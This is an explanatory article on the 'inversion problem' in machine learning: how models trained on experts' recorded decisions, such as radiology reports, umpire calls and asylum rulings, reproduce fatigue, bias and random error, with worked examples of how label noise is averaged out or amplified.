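# The inversion problem: predicting what an expert says versus what the expert would judge

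## What a system trained on expert decisions is asked to predict

The inversion problem arises in machine learning when developers train a program on records of what people did, but its users want to know what those people thought, or would have thought on reflection. For example, developers train software to read chest X-rays using radiologists' written findings, but a hospital buys it to learn what a good radiologist would conclude about a new patient. A radiologist's written finding is often the same as their best judgment, but when the two differ, the software is trained to predict the written finding.

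Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) named this difficulty in *The Inversion Problem* and argued that it also affects programs that grade essays, screen résumés, handle college admissions or decide legal cases. In medicine, most such software is for radiology, which accounts for 1,059 of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, reported in September that the FDA had cleared another program, which finds lung nodules, collapsed lungs and other abnormalities.

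### How developers build an X-ray reader

The work begins with old X-rays. A large hospital has hundreds of thousands, each with the report a radiologist wrote at the time. The CheXpert collection, which Stanford University released in 2019, holds 224,316 images from 65,240 patients (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, 2026).

The training procedure needs something simpler than prose, so the developers reduce each report to a set of labels. For CheXpert, software searched the reports for 14 findings and marked each one positive, negative or uncertain. Each of these expert labels is a recorded decision, meaning what an expert said, wrote or chose on one case on one occasion, and the developers treat it as the correct answer. Some collections use new readings of the images instead. For VinDr-CXR, three radiologists independently labeled each of 15,000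 training images, and five experts agreed on the labels for another 3,000. That takes a lot of specialists' time, and Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, write that developers still train mostly on labels from reports.

The next step is to fit the program to the labels. For each finding, the program turns an image into a number between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the label is "positive". At first these estimates are useless. The training procedure compares them with the labels, slightly adjusts the program's internal settings to move the estimates toward the labels, and repeats this many times across the collection. The FDA's glossary of AI terms describes the aim as predictions "as close as possible to the target values in the training data". Learning from examples that come with answers is called supervised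 learning, and the examples make up the training set.

Some newer systems first learn to match images with the full text of radiologists' reports, and developers add labels afterward. The radiologists' words enter the program in a different form, but it still learns from them.

A program could do well on the training set by memorizing it. Developers therefore hold back a test set of images not used in training and compare the program's predictions with the images' labels. *Good machine learning practice for medical device development guiding principles*, which the British government publishes, calls for the two sets to be independent, including in the patients and hospital sites they come from.

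CXRDetectAI, which the FDA cleared in July 2026, flags X-rays with signs of fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) or air there (pneumothorax) so that specialists can read them sooner. Its maker tested it on 839 X-rays from outside the training data. The program flagged 96.4% of those with an effusion (its sensitivity) and correctly left unflagged 93.8% of those without one (its specificity). The maker classified 247 of the 839 X-rays as showing an effusion, and both percentages depend on that classification being correct.

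### Three targets under one name

The FDA's glossary gives "ground truth" as a synonym for "reference standard", the answer key in such a test. That usage conflates three things an X-ray reader might aim at. The first is the recorded decision. The second is the expert's considered judgment, what the expert would conclude when rested, attentive, properly informed and given time to reflect. The third is the ground truth in the strict sense, the fact the expert is judging, such as whether the patient has the disease.

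A hypothetical patient has a cough and a faint shadow low in her right lung. At the end of a long shift, a radiologist reads her X-ray, misses the shadow and records the decision that her chest is clear. The next morning, with more time and the patient's notes, the same radiologist would notice the shadow and make the considered judgment that she has pneumonia. She is actually bleeding into her lung. Infection and bleeding can both fill the lung's air spaces, and the X-ray alone may not show which has done so, so even a rested expert who reasons well can be wrong.

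If this X-ray goes into a training set, its label will be "clear". A program will count as correct if it answers "clear" for this patient and mistaken if it answers "pneumonia" or "bleeding".

Many systems answer only yes or no, so at least two of the three targets (the recorded answer, the expert's judgment and the truth) must match. Mistakes can also cancel out. Suppose a rested radiologist would mistake a blood vessel for a nodule, but the same radiologist, when tired, doesn't notice the shape at all. The recorded answer, "no nodule", is correct by luck but differs from the expert's judgment.

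It is hard to establish how often the targets differ in practice, because the archive holds only the recorded decision. Fytas and colleagues provide partial evidence. They compared labels from the original reports on 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge University Hospitals with fresh readings of the images by two consultant radiologists, with a senior colleague settling disagreements. Across 12 findings, the fresh readings were positive 794 times, and in 469 of those cases (59%) the label from the original report was negative. Of the 618 positive labels from the reports, 245 (40%) were negative on the fresh reading.

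Errors in the reports do not explain all of this. The consultants did not have the patients' histories, which radiologists normally use, so their readings fall short of considered judgment in that respect, even if they are better than the reports in others. A radiologist may also notice something minor and leave it out of the report. The fresh readings did not settle the truth either. On atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the two consultants' agreement scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When two specialists disagree about whether a lung is partly collapsed, one of them is wrong, even if both looked carefully.

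The record itself can be ambiguous. American radiology reports often have a "findings" section, which describes the image, and an "impression" section, which sums it up. Fytas and colleagues labeled the two sections separately for another set of 735 X-rays from a Boston hospital. Although the same radiologist had written both sections, the average agreement score between their labels was only 0.31 across four findings. Developers who train a system on radiologists' reports therefore have to decide which part of the report to use.

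### When the ground truth is another reading

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that physical facts are rarely available to use in place of the radiologist's opinion, and that what is treated as one is often another expert's opinion. Their example is the biopsy, whose result is usually the judgment of a pathologist who has looked at the tissue.

In two published tests of medical AI, the "ground truth" consists of expert labels. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* used pathology reports together with the agreement of two radiologists for cancers, and the radiologists' agreement alone for benign cases. *Accurate auto-labeling of chest X-ray images based on quantitative similarity* used the majority view of seven radiologists.

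A pathologist's reading is usually better evidence of cancer than a radiologist's, because the pathologist examines cells from the lesion and the radiologist examines an image of it. But the pathologist's reading is still a recorded decision, and fatigue may have affected it too.

### Inferring a judgment from behavior

Kleinberg and colleagues define inversion problems as those "in which the goal involves mental states not directly measured in behavioral data". The inversion is the step of working backward from the behavior to the mental state. The definition covers the gap between what an expert recorded and what the expert would judge, but not the gap between that judgment and the truth. For the patient with the shadow on her lung, a perfect inversion would return "pneumonia" even though she is bleeding.

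The idea comes from the natural sciences, and sonar is an example. A submarine commander cannot see out and has only the time a pulse of sound takes to return. To turn that time into a distance, the sonar needs the speed of sound in the surrounding water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. Physics gives the relation between time and distance. If sound travels at 1,500 meters a second and the echo takes two seconds, the object is 1,500 meters away, since the pulse goes out and back. It is much easier to mistake behavior for the mental state behind it than to mistake a list of echo times for a picture of the sea floor, because a click looks like a preference and a diagnosis looks like an expert's opinion.

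Their other illustration is an imaginary "smart pantry" that restocks a kitchen according to what its owner eats. The owner cannot resist Doritos and has always kept just a few small bags. The pantry detects how quickly they run out and orders bigger ones, and the owner ends up eating far more than they want to. The example derives from Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, in which a party host keeps refilling the potato chips because the guests keep eating them.

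Ten more years of eating records would let the pantry predict the owner's eating more precisely. They would not reveal how much the owner wants to eat. The same holds for X-rays, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that radiologists report a nodule in 12% of X-rays of a certain kind, and that a program trained on millions of reports predicts this rate exactly. Let *j* be the share of these X-rays in which the radiologists would find a nodule on reflection, and *m* the share of those nodules that they overlook on the day. Leaving false alarms aside, the rate of reported nodules is

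*r* = *j* × (1 − *m*).

If radiologists overlook nothing, *j* is 12%. If they overlook two nodules in five, *j* is 20%, because 0.20 × 0.60 is also 0.12. The reports would show the same rate either way. More reports make the estimate of *r* more precise but leave *j* and *m* as uncertain as before. To separate them, a developer needs other information about how often radiologists miss what they would otherwise see, just as the sonar needs the speed of sound. Kleinberg and colleagues look for it in psychology, particularly in research on lapses such as fatigue and inattention.

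They also distinguish inversion from the familiar engineering task of balancing several goals. A route planner can trade driving time against fuel because it has figures for both. An X-ray archive records what experts said but not their considered judgment, so a system trained on it can't weigh one against the other.

The argument shows that the gap can exist and that prediction alone cannot close it, but how much harm the gap does is an empirical question. For recommendation feeds, Kleinberg and colleagues could cite an audit of Facebook in the United States and India. It found that the feed ranked posts by friends of another race or religion lower, although users said they valued those posts about as much as other friends' posts. For automated expertise, they acknowledged in 2023 that they lacked such direct evidence. They had one empirical case, on knee pain, and general findings about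 how experts err, and they expected the consequences to be substantial. They also suggested that inversion problems may be more common than tasks where only behavior matters, but they based this on how easily examples came to them while writing, which is weak evidence of frequency.

### When behavior is the right target

Some users do want to know what people will do. Kleinberg and colleagues write that if a company only wants its feed to keep people clicking, a program that predicts clicks is the right tool and there is no inversion problem to solve.

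Forecasts of official decisions are similar. A lawyer advising a client on whether to settle wants to know how a particular judge will rule next month, not what the judge would conclude after a week's reflection, because the client will be bound by the actual ruling. If the judge is impatient with afternoon cases, the forecast should take that into account. Likewise, a hospital manager who needs to know how many patients the radiologists will send for further scans should want the model to reflect the radiologists' habits, including the bad ones.

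The difficulty returns if someone uses the same model for a different purpose. Suppose the court adopts the lawyer's forecasting program to recommend rulings to new judges. Its predictions are as accurate as before, but it now recommends being short with afternoon cases because past judges were.

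## Why an expert's recorded decision departs from the expert's judgment

A judge who is impatient late in the day may give a ruling they would not stand by after more thought. Fatigue, inattention, the order of cases and the wording of a question can also lead experts to record decisions that differ from what they would conclude on reflection. Whether these departures follow a pattern in the data matters to anyone training an algorithm.

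A radiologist who overlooks a broken rib because the phone rang has made a random error, which varies from occasion to occasion and follows no pattern in the algorithm's data. If radiologists regularly overlook breaks near the edge of the image, the error is systematic, because it recurs for a recognizable kind of case. Training tends to average out random errors and reproduce systematic ones. Sometimes a decision looks wrong only because the data are incomplete. A radiologist who knows where the patient hurts may correctly report a break that is barely visible. Such knowledge is private information if the expert had it but the algorithm's data leave it out.

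### Errors that change with the occasion

Radiologists make more mistakes when they are tired, but the size of the effect depends on how long they have worked. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) describes an experiment in which 20 radiologists and 20 trainees looked for fractures in the same 60 cases before and after a day's work. Each reader's score was the chance that they would rate a random case with a fracture as more suspicious than a random case without one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect reading scores 1. The average score fell from 0.885 before work to 0.852 after.

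In a similar experiment with lung nodules, trainees' accuracy fell from 79% to 75% over the day, while senior radiologists showed no such decline. Night work had a larger effect. Twelve radiologists reading bone X-rays scored 0.926 by day and 0.806 after an overnight shift.

Hospital records also show more errors late in long shifts. In one set of 8,062 images, ten trainees worked for more than ten hours at a stretch. Their preliminary reports differed seriously from the final ones in 2% of cases during the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. *Errors in Radiology*, a 2024 review, reports that 29% of the errors on these 12-hour night shifts fell in the last two hours, compared with the 17% expected if errors were spread evenly.

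Fatigue may do no measurable harm within a short session. Taylor-Phillips led a trial of more than a million women in English breast screening, in which two people read each batch of about 35 mammograms. In half of the pairs both readers used the same order, and in the other half one reader worked backward so that the two would finish on different women's images. If attention flagged toward the end of a batch, the pairs working in opposite directions should have found more cancers. The detection rates were almost identical (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.06).

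Kleinberg and colleagues cite the 2019 review for the claim that errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift, but the review contains no such figure. They also write that, as far as they know, developers of medical algorithms typically do not collect data on how long the radiologist had been working. Without that information, errors from fatigue look random. These errors become partly systematic if tired radiologists see some kinds of case more often than rested ones do. For example, if a hospital X-rays most of its car-crash victims at night, when its radiologists are tired, its records will contain more missed fractures for crash victims than for other patients.

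The previous case can also influence a decision. After several heads in a row, many people feel that tails is due, although the odds have not changed. This mistake is called the gambler's fallacy. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, looked for signs of it among baseball umpires, asylum judges and loan officers.

When a baseball batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire calls it a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an area over home plate between roughly the batter's chest and knees, and a ball if it didn't. Chen and colleagues used pitch-tracking data to study about 1.5 million such calls from 2008 to 2012. For pitches in the same place, umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if their previous call had been a strike. The effect was ten to fifteen times larger for pitches near the edge of the zone than for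 obvious ones. Under the rules, only the pitch's location matters, so these differences are mistakes.

US immigration courts assign asylum cases to judges at random, and each judge generally hears them in order of arrival. Across 150,357 decisions, judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted the previous application. The study's headline figure of 3.3 points comes from a narrower sample, which excludes judges who granted or refused nearly every application. The sample includes only pairs of cases that a judge decided on the same day and that started the same way, either with the applicant coming forward or with the authorities catching the applicant.

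To see how many rulings this changes, let *a* be the share of applications that judges grant and *d* the drop in the chance of a grant when the previous applicant succeeded rather than failed. After a grant, the chance of another is *d*(1 − *a*) below average. After a refusal, it is *da* above average. Grants precede a share *a* of cases and refusals precede the rest, so the order of cases changes a share of decisions equal to

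*a* × *d*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *a*) × *da* = 2*da*(1 − *a*).

Chen and colleagues put this at 1.6% in the narrower sample. In the full sample, where judges granted 29% of applications, the same formula gives about 0.2% of decisions. The effect is small, but the stakes for the applicant are high.

The largest effects came from an experiment with bank loan officers in India. Each officer reviewed six past loan applications in random order. When officers earned the same for approving a bad loan as a good one, they were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application if they had just approved the previous one. Among officers with moderate approval rates, the drop was 23 points, enough to change 9% of decisions. That drop shrank to about 5 points when their pay depended on accuracy. The effect was also weaker among officers who spent longer on a file, which suggests that hurried decisions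 are more prone to it.

The gambler's fallacy may not be the cause, because Chen and colleagues could not rule out a contrast effect, in which an ordinary application looks worse because the previous one was excellent. Either way, the previous application has no bearing on the merits of the next. Kleinberg and colleagues cite the study when they suggest that a radiologist may think a positive X-ray is due after several negative ones, but the study included no radiologists. If radiologists do make this error, it will look random in any archive that does not record the order in which the X-rays were read.

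Experts also contradict themselves without identifiable cause. To measure this, researchers can have the same experts judge the same cases twice, as in the fracture experiment. But that experiment's accuracy scores give only the net change. A reader who corrects five of the morning's mistakes in the evening and makes five new ones may get the same score both times. A better measure of inconsistency is how often a reader's two answers to the same case differ.

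Suppose a reader answers each yes-or-no question twice, and each answer has an independent chance *e* of departing from the reader's considered judgment. The two answers differ when exactly one of them departs, which happens with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). If a reader's answers differ on 10% of cases, *e* is about 5%. This method cannot detect an error that the reader makes both times, as when a radiologist always overlooks nodules behind the heart.

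### Errors that recur

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes the best-known demonstration of inattention among radiologists, an experiment by Drew and colleagues (2013). They asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for lung nodules in five CT scans each. The last scan included an inserted picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

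The gorilla result does not tell us how often radiologists miss a diagnosis, because a gorilla is not a disease and nobody had asked them to look for one. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding et al., 2024) describes a more realistic test with MRI scans of 60 patients who had known lesions. On a routine reading, neuroradiologists missed lesions in 21 of the patients. Two radiologists who were told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in 55.5 of the 60 patients, on average. Many readers did not notice visible lesions when they were not looking for them. The comparison is an imperfect measure of the gap between a recorded decision and a considered judgment, because the two radiologists had a hint about what to find.

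It is harder to show why radiologists miss things. Inattentional blindness means failing to notice something visible but unexpected while concentrating on something else. Hults and colleagues reviewed 14 papers on it in medicine and concluded that most did not clearly separate it from other causes. In one study, participants viewed three X-rays with a gorilla in them, and anyone who spotted the first would have been looking for the others. When patients had an extra rib, only about a quarter of the initial reports on CT scans taken for other purposes mentioned it, but some radiologists may have seen the rib and left it out as minor.

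These omissions are systematic when they involve a recognizable type of finding, such as one unrelated to the reason for the scan, though chance may still determine which radiologist misses it on a given day.

Baseball umpires' calls show a systematic error. Kleinberg and colleagues reproduce a 2010 chart of where pitches crossed the plate and how often umpires called them strikes. The umpires' strike zone is an irregular oval, shorter and wider than the rule book's rectangle, and a robot umpire trained on their calls would learn the oval.

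The official zone has since changed. From the 2026 season, players in Major League Baseball can challenge an umpire's call, and an automated system decides the challenge. According to FanGraphs' *The Strike Zone Is Shrinking. Here's How*, the system's zone is a flat rectangle above the middle of home plate, as wide as the plate (17 inches) and running from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. For a batter six feet tall, that is from 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground. The zone that Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site, used for earlier seasons was at the front of the plate and varied with the batter's stance (Baseball Savant, 2026).

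The league chose the new zone partly because of how umpires had been calling pitches. The rule book had defined a three-dimensional zone, so a falling pitch could clip the bottom of the front edge, drop below the zone and still be a strike. The Athol Daily News reported in 2023 that umpires usually didn't call those pitches strikes. The league tried an automated zone at the front of the plate and a three-dimensional one before it settled on the midpoint. According to AARP, it wanted a zone "generally acceptable to players", and league vice president Joe Martinez called the zone "probably the hardest question" in testing the system.

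The choice of rectangle affects what counts as an error. The MLB Players Association's *ABS Challenge Strike Zone Comparison* compares the new rectangle with the area in which umpires had been calling at least half of pitches strikes. That area extended 0.76 inches above the rectangle and 1.06 inches below it. The umpires' zone was shorter than the rectangle in the 2010 chart but is taller than the new one, although umpires' habits may also have changed between the two comparisons.

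Some of the gap may have come from the league's grading standard rather than from umpires' errors. The league graded umpires against another zone, which had an inch of tolerance above and below according to the players' union, or two inches according to Sports Illustrated. An umpire who called a strike on a pitch just outside the rule book's zone could have been doing what the league expected.

The effect of the count, the number of balls and strikes on the batter so far, is better evidence of error. The union's data show that the called zone shrinks when the count favors the pitcher and grows when it favors the batter, although the rules don't adjust the zone for the count. An algorithm with the count in its data could learn this habit as easily as it learns the rounded corners. In the same data, umpires also seem inconsistent. They called strikes on more than 99% of pitches over the heart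 of the plate, but on only 50% to 70% of pitches in the corners just inside the new rectangle. Part of the variation in those corner calls comes from differences between umpires and from the exact position of each pitch.

An expert can also give a careful answer to a slightly different question from the one the user has in mind. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of this with made-up rules for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. The researchers collected 2,000 pictures or comments for each rule. Twenty people saw each item with the rule and said whether the item broke it. Another 20 did not see the rule and said only whether each of the three features was present. If they said yes to any feature, the researchers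 counted a violation.

The factual questions produced more violations, even though the two methods should give the same answer, since an item breaks the rule exactly when it has one of the features. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Telling people the purpose of the factual questions, for instance that the meals were meant to be healthy, did not remove the difference.

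Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct judgments of whether new items broke the rules. The models trained on factual answers were less accurate and more often predicted violations where people saw none. Accuracy fell about as much as it would from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data.

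One explanation the researchers offer is that people give the benefit of the doubt when a "yes" accuses someone of breaking a rule. The difference would then be systematic, because it would recur in borderline cases. Rest and more time might not remove it, since both groups may have answered their own question properly. The gap is well measured for these four rules, but the participants were online crowd workers, so it is unclear how far the wording of a question shifts the answers of judges or doctors.

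### Facts missing from the data

An asylum hearing typically lasts several hours, and the judge hears a government lawyer cross-examine the applicant. The case data that Chen and colleagues used contain much less: the applicant's nationality, family size, whether the applicant had a lawyer, how the case began and when the hearing took place. Two applicants who match on all of these may have told very different stories. If the judge believes only one of them, both decisions may be sound, but the difference looks arbitrary in the data.

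Over the same four years in the New York immigration court, two judges granted fewer than 10% of applications and three granted more than 80%. The court assigned cases at random, so each judge should have heard a similar mix of strong and weak stories. The gap must therefore come mainly from the judges rather than from private information about the cases. But it does not show that any of them departed from their own considered judgment, because a strict judge and a lenient one might each defend their record after long reflection.

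The expert can also lack information. The consultants who reread the Cambridge X-rays did not have the patients' histories, and specialists who label images for developers may not see the patient's earlier images.

Private information is hard to measure because, by definition, it is missing from the records. When two applications match in the records, a judge may grant only one because its testimony was convincing, or because the judge had just refused someone else. A developer who has only the case data cannot tell which reason applied.

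## What an algorithm learns from expert decisions

A recorded decision mixes the expert's judgment with errors of several kinds, and training affects each ingredient differently. The mathematics is simplest with a numerical label. Suppose that radiologists rate each X-ray from 0 to 100 for how strongly they suspect a fracture, and a developer trains an algorithm on the ratings. Each rating *L* is a sum of three parts:

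*L* = *J*(*x*, *u*) + *b*(*x*, *s*) + *e*.

Here *x* is all the case information in the algorithm's data, such as the image and the patient's age, and *u* is the radiologist's private information, such as where the patient hurts. *J* is the radiologist's considered judgment, which draws on both. Systematic error, *b*, depends on the case and on *s*, the radiologist's state, such as how long they have been on shift. Random error, *e*, averages zero for every kind of case.

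Developers often train such an algorithm to minimize the squared difference between its predictions and the labels. Suppose that three X-rays look identical in the data and have ratings of 40, 50 and 90. The algorithm has to make the same prediction, *c*, for all three. The squared differences add up to 1,400 + 3(*c* − 60)², which is smallest when *c* is 60, the average rating. With enough data and a flexible enough algorithm, the prediction for any *x* therefore approaches the average label of cases with that *x*. If E[*L* | *x*] stands for this average, then

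E[*L* | *x*] = E[*J* | *x*] + E[*b* | *x*].

Random error averages out because its mean is zero. If it typically moves a single rating by 20 points, it moves the average of 100 ratings by only about 2, since averaging divides the typical error by the square root of the number of ratings.

More data does not remove systematic error. If radiologists underrate fractures near the edge of the image by 15 points, a million more ratings will only reproduce that 15-point error more precisely. Cross, Choma and Onofrey (2024) warn in their review *Bias in medical AI* that expert labels can carry cognitive biases and substandard care into a model this way.

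An algorithm trained on expert decisions loses most of the expert's private information, even when the expert used it well. Suppose that 100 asylum applicants match in every recorded respect, and that a judge who heard them all would believe 30 and grant them asylum, even after long reflection. An algorithm with only the records gives each applicant a 30% chance. If it has to answer yes or no, it refuses all of them. It can recover private information only as far as that information correlates with the recorded data. For example, if applicants with lawyers tend to give clearer testimony, the algorithm can learn to favor them.

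*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) similarly attributes labeling errors to the difficulty of the item, the labeler's lasting tendencies, and passing conditions such as fatigue. The researchers applied this scheme to 500 pairs of sentences, for which four people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. The odds that a label differed from the consensus were about nine times higher for ambiguous pairs. Part of that difference comes from the method, because the researchers used the labelers' own answers to decide which pairs were ambiguous.

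Two months later, the same four people reviewed the labels and the reasons given for them, without knowing whose they were. A labeler's rejection of their own earlier answer is better evidence that it departed from their considered judgment than disagreement with the group is. By this measure, the odds of an error were about a third lower for ambiguous pairs, and the error rate depended mostly on the labeler. Four labelers are too few to generalize from, but the result suggests that some apparent systematic errors against a consensus are settled differences of opinion.

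### When fatigue carries over

Kleinberg and colleagues write that an algorithm that simply predicts what radiologists say "will automate all of these biases", and their first example is fatigue. Whether the algorithm would automate the bias from fatigue depends on which cases radiologists read when they are tired.

Suppose tired radiologists rate every X-ray 10 points too low, and they are tired for a quarter of their readings. If they are equally likely to be tired for every kind of case, the average rating of each kind drops by 2.5 points, and so does every prediction. The algorithm still ranks patients in the right order, and unlike a radiologist, it doesn't get worse as the night goes on. The hospital can compensate for the low predictions by lowering its cutoff for further review by 2.5 points.

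In the earlier example of a hospital that X-rays most of its car-crash victims at night, suppose a tired radiologist reads 80% of their X-rays but only 20% of other patients'. Crash victims' ratings are then 8 points too low on average, and other patients' are 2 points too low. If the data include who was in a crash, the algorithm will rate a crash victim 6 points below another patient whose X-ray is equally suspicious. It will do this at any hour, because it has learned to associate the lower ratings with crashes rather than with the time of day.

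Fatigue can also cause lasting errors when tired hours are spread evenly across cases, if it affects some cases more than others. If tired radiologists underrate only faint fractures, the algorithm will underrate faint fractures and rate obvious ones correctly, so no single change of cutoff works for both.

Errors from the gambler's fallacy, which Kleinberg and colleagues also list, should mostly average out, because the result of the previous case is unrelated to the merits of the next.

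Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan (2023), in *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue*, studied 129,228 visits to one hospital's emergency department, where 60 physicians worked 11,592 shifts. They trained a model to tell from a note whether the physician had worked at least five of the past seven days or was on a first shift in a week. Given one note of each kind, the model gave the busier physician's note the higher fatigue score about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

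Busy and rested physicians saw patients of similar age, sex and race. Of 154 reasons for coming to the hospital, 10 differed significantly between the two groups, when chance alone would produce about 8. An algorithm trained on these physicians' decisions would therefore have little basis for associating a busy week with a particular kind of patient.

Night shifts are a more likely problem. Patients who arrived between 1 a.m. and 6 a.m. saw the overnight physician, and the model detected more fatigue in those notes. It also detected more fatigue in notes about Black and Hispanic patients than in notes about white patients. This difference was more than twice the overnight effect for Black patients and nearly four times for Hispanic patients. Workload did not vary with race, so it cannot explain the difference. Physicians may have paid less attention to Black and Hispanic patients, or the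 model may have responded to something else in the notes. If physicians were less attentive, an algorithm trained on their decisions could learn to give these patients worse care.

The published version of the study, *A machine learning model using clinical notes to identify physician fatigue* (2025), reports that the share of heart-attack tests that came back positive was 19% lower for each standard-deviation increase in predicted fatigue. This suggests that physicians were choosing the wrong patients to test. In the 2023 version, the number of days worked had no detectable effect on that share.

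Notes written by a language model scored 74% higher on predicted fatigue than physicians' notes. This is weak evidence that language models learn fatigue from tired writers, because the fatigue score depends heavily on how predictable the words are. A model trained to predict the next word will produce predictable text whether or not tired people wrote its training text.

### How a 60% miss rate becomes 100%

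Many systems have to answer yes or no, and then random error no longer averages zero. If "diseased" counts as 1 and "healthy" as 0, an error on a diseased patient can only lower the label, and an error on a healthy patient can only raise it. Let *p* be the share of patients with a given *x* who have the disease, *m* the share of those whom the expert misses, and *f* the share of healthy patients whom the expert wrongly calls diseased. The share of "diseased" labels is

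*q* = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

A classifier that predicts the likelier label answers "diseased" when *q* is above one half.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, an expert errs at random 20% of the time on 900 patients, some diseased and some healthy. The other 100 patients are all diseased and share a recognizable feature, such as a nodule behind the heart, and the expert misses the disease in 60% of them. A developer trains a classifier on a large number of labels like these, using images detailed enough to reveal both the kind of case and whether the patient is diseased.

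| Cases | Number | Expert correct | Classifier correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 900 | 720 | 900 |
| Nodule behind the heart | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 760 (76%) | 900 (90%) |

In the ordinary cases, 80% of the labels for any given kind of image are correct, so the more common label is always the true one. For the nodules behind the heart, 60% of the labels are "healthy", so the classifier labels them all "healthy". It is 14 percentage points more accurate than the expert overall, but it misses all of these nodules, while the expert misses 60% of them.

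The classifier may miss more disease overall. If 100 of the 900 ordinary patients are diseased, the expert misses 80 cases, 20 among those patients and 60 among the patients with hidden nodules, while the classifier misses 100. The classifier is still more accurate because it avoids the expert's 160 false alarms.

The loss happens when the classifier turns a probability into an answer. Before that, it gives diseased patients in the ordinary cases a probability of 0.8, healthy patients 0.2, and patients with hidden nodules 0.4. Any cutoff between 0.2 and 0.4 would classify all 1,000 patients correctly. But a developer who picks the cutoff that best fits the expert's labels will choose one above 0.4.

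Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, worked out the general conditions under which the more likely label is also more likely to be correct. If every case has the same chance of a wrong label, this holds for any error rate below 50%. When the image leaves the diagnosis uncertain, one-sided errors can make it fail at much lower rates. Suppose that 60% of patients with a certain faint shadow have the disease, and the expert misses 30% of those and raises no false alarms. The expert then labels 42% of the patients with this shadow as diseased (*q* = 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42), so the classifier answers "healthy" although most of them have the disease. At that miss rate, the classifier reports the disease only when it is at least 71% likely.

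The training method matters too. Cannings and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels at random in a simulated task where even the best possible classifier is wrong 7% of the time. As the training set grew, the error rates of two standard methods came close to 7%, while that of a third, linear discriminant analysis, stayed well above it.

Random error also distorts research that uses labels to measure an effect, because it makes groups look more alike than they are. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates a drug trial in which the drug's true effect on side effects is set to 1.0. A labeler who makes random errors produces an estimate of 0.62. Two other labelers are more accurate overall, but one undercounts side effects among patients who took the drug, which gives an estimate of 0.37, and the other undercounts them among patients who did not, which gives 1.43.

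Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, measured amplification in a task with known answers. Fifty people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on the 5,000 answers, and it answered "sad" for 65% of new sets. Like the classifier in the worked example, it was more accurate than the people (66% against 63%) but more biased.

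Further tests showed that random error drives this amplification. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on correct labels and switched 3% of them to "sad", it leaned toward "sad" by about 3 percentage points. When they used random labels, 53% of them "sad", it answered "sad" every time. Such labels offer nothing else to learn, so the best prediction is always the more common answer. The more random error experts' decisions contain, the more easily a small bias can dominate the algorithm's predictions.

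The bias then spread to new participants, who answered "sad" 49.9% of the time before they saw the network's answers and 56.3% while they were seeing them. None of these people were experts and they had half a second per judgment, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for radiologists.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Researchers can test these predictions on medical images by corrupting some of the labels and retraining the system. Hibi, Zhu and Tyrrell (2023), in *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?*, did this with children's chest X-rays from a hospital in Guangzhou, China. They trained a neural network on 1,000 images, half of them with pneumonia, and treated the original labels as correct. In some runs they introduced errors in both directions, and in others they only changed "normal" to "pneumonia" or only the reverse. They changed between 5% and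 25% of all labels, so in the one-sided runs at 25%, half the images in one class were mislabeled. They ran each version five times and tested it on 624 other images with the original labels.

The network ranked a random pneumonia image above a random normal one 65% to 79% of the time, and this score fell by roughly half a point for each percentage point increase in wrong labels. Hibi and colleagues trained a second version to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image, which makes it harder for the network to memorize individual labels. This version scored 75% to 84%.

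One-sided errors did not do significantly more harm than errors in both directions. This doesn't contradict the theory, because Hibi and colleagues chose which images to mislabel at random. Their "systematic" errors all went in the same direction but weren't tied to a recognizable kind of case, so the network had no pattern to learn. The score also measures only ranking, so it would not have shown the amplification in the 1,000-case example. In that example, the classifier's probabilities rank every diseased patient above every healthy one, even though its yes-or-no answers miss all 100 hidden nodules.

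The scores fell for another reason. With so few images, the network memorized wrong labels instead of averaging over them. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes this risk for deep neural networks in general. So random error averages out only if the training set is large enough or the developers prevent memorization. The second version's advantage may also be overstated. Hibi and colleagues describe the images used for tuning as mislabeled in one place and correctly labeled in another. If the labels were correct, that version had help that developers often lack. Hibi and colleagues also expect that a bias shared by all readers would be nearly impossible to correct, because the resulting model would be "accurate but biased".

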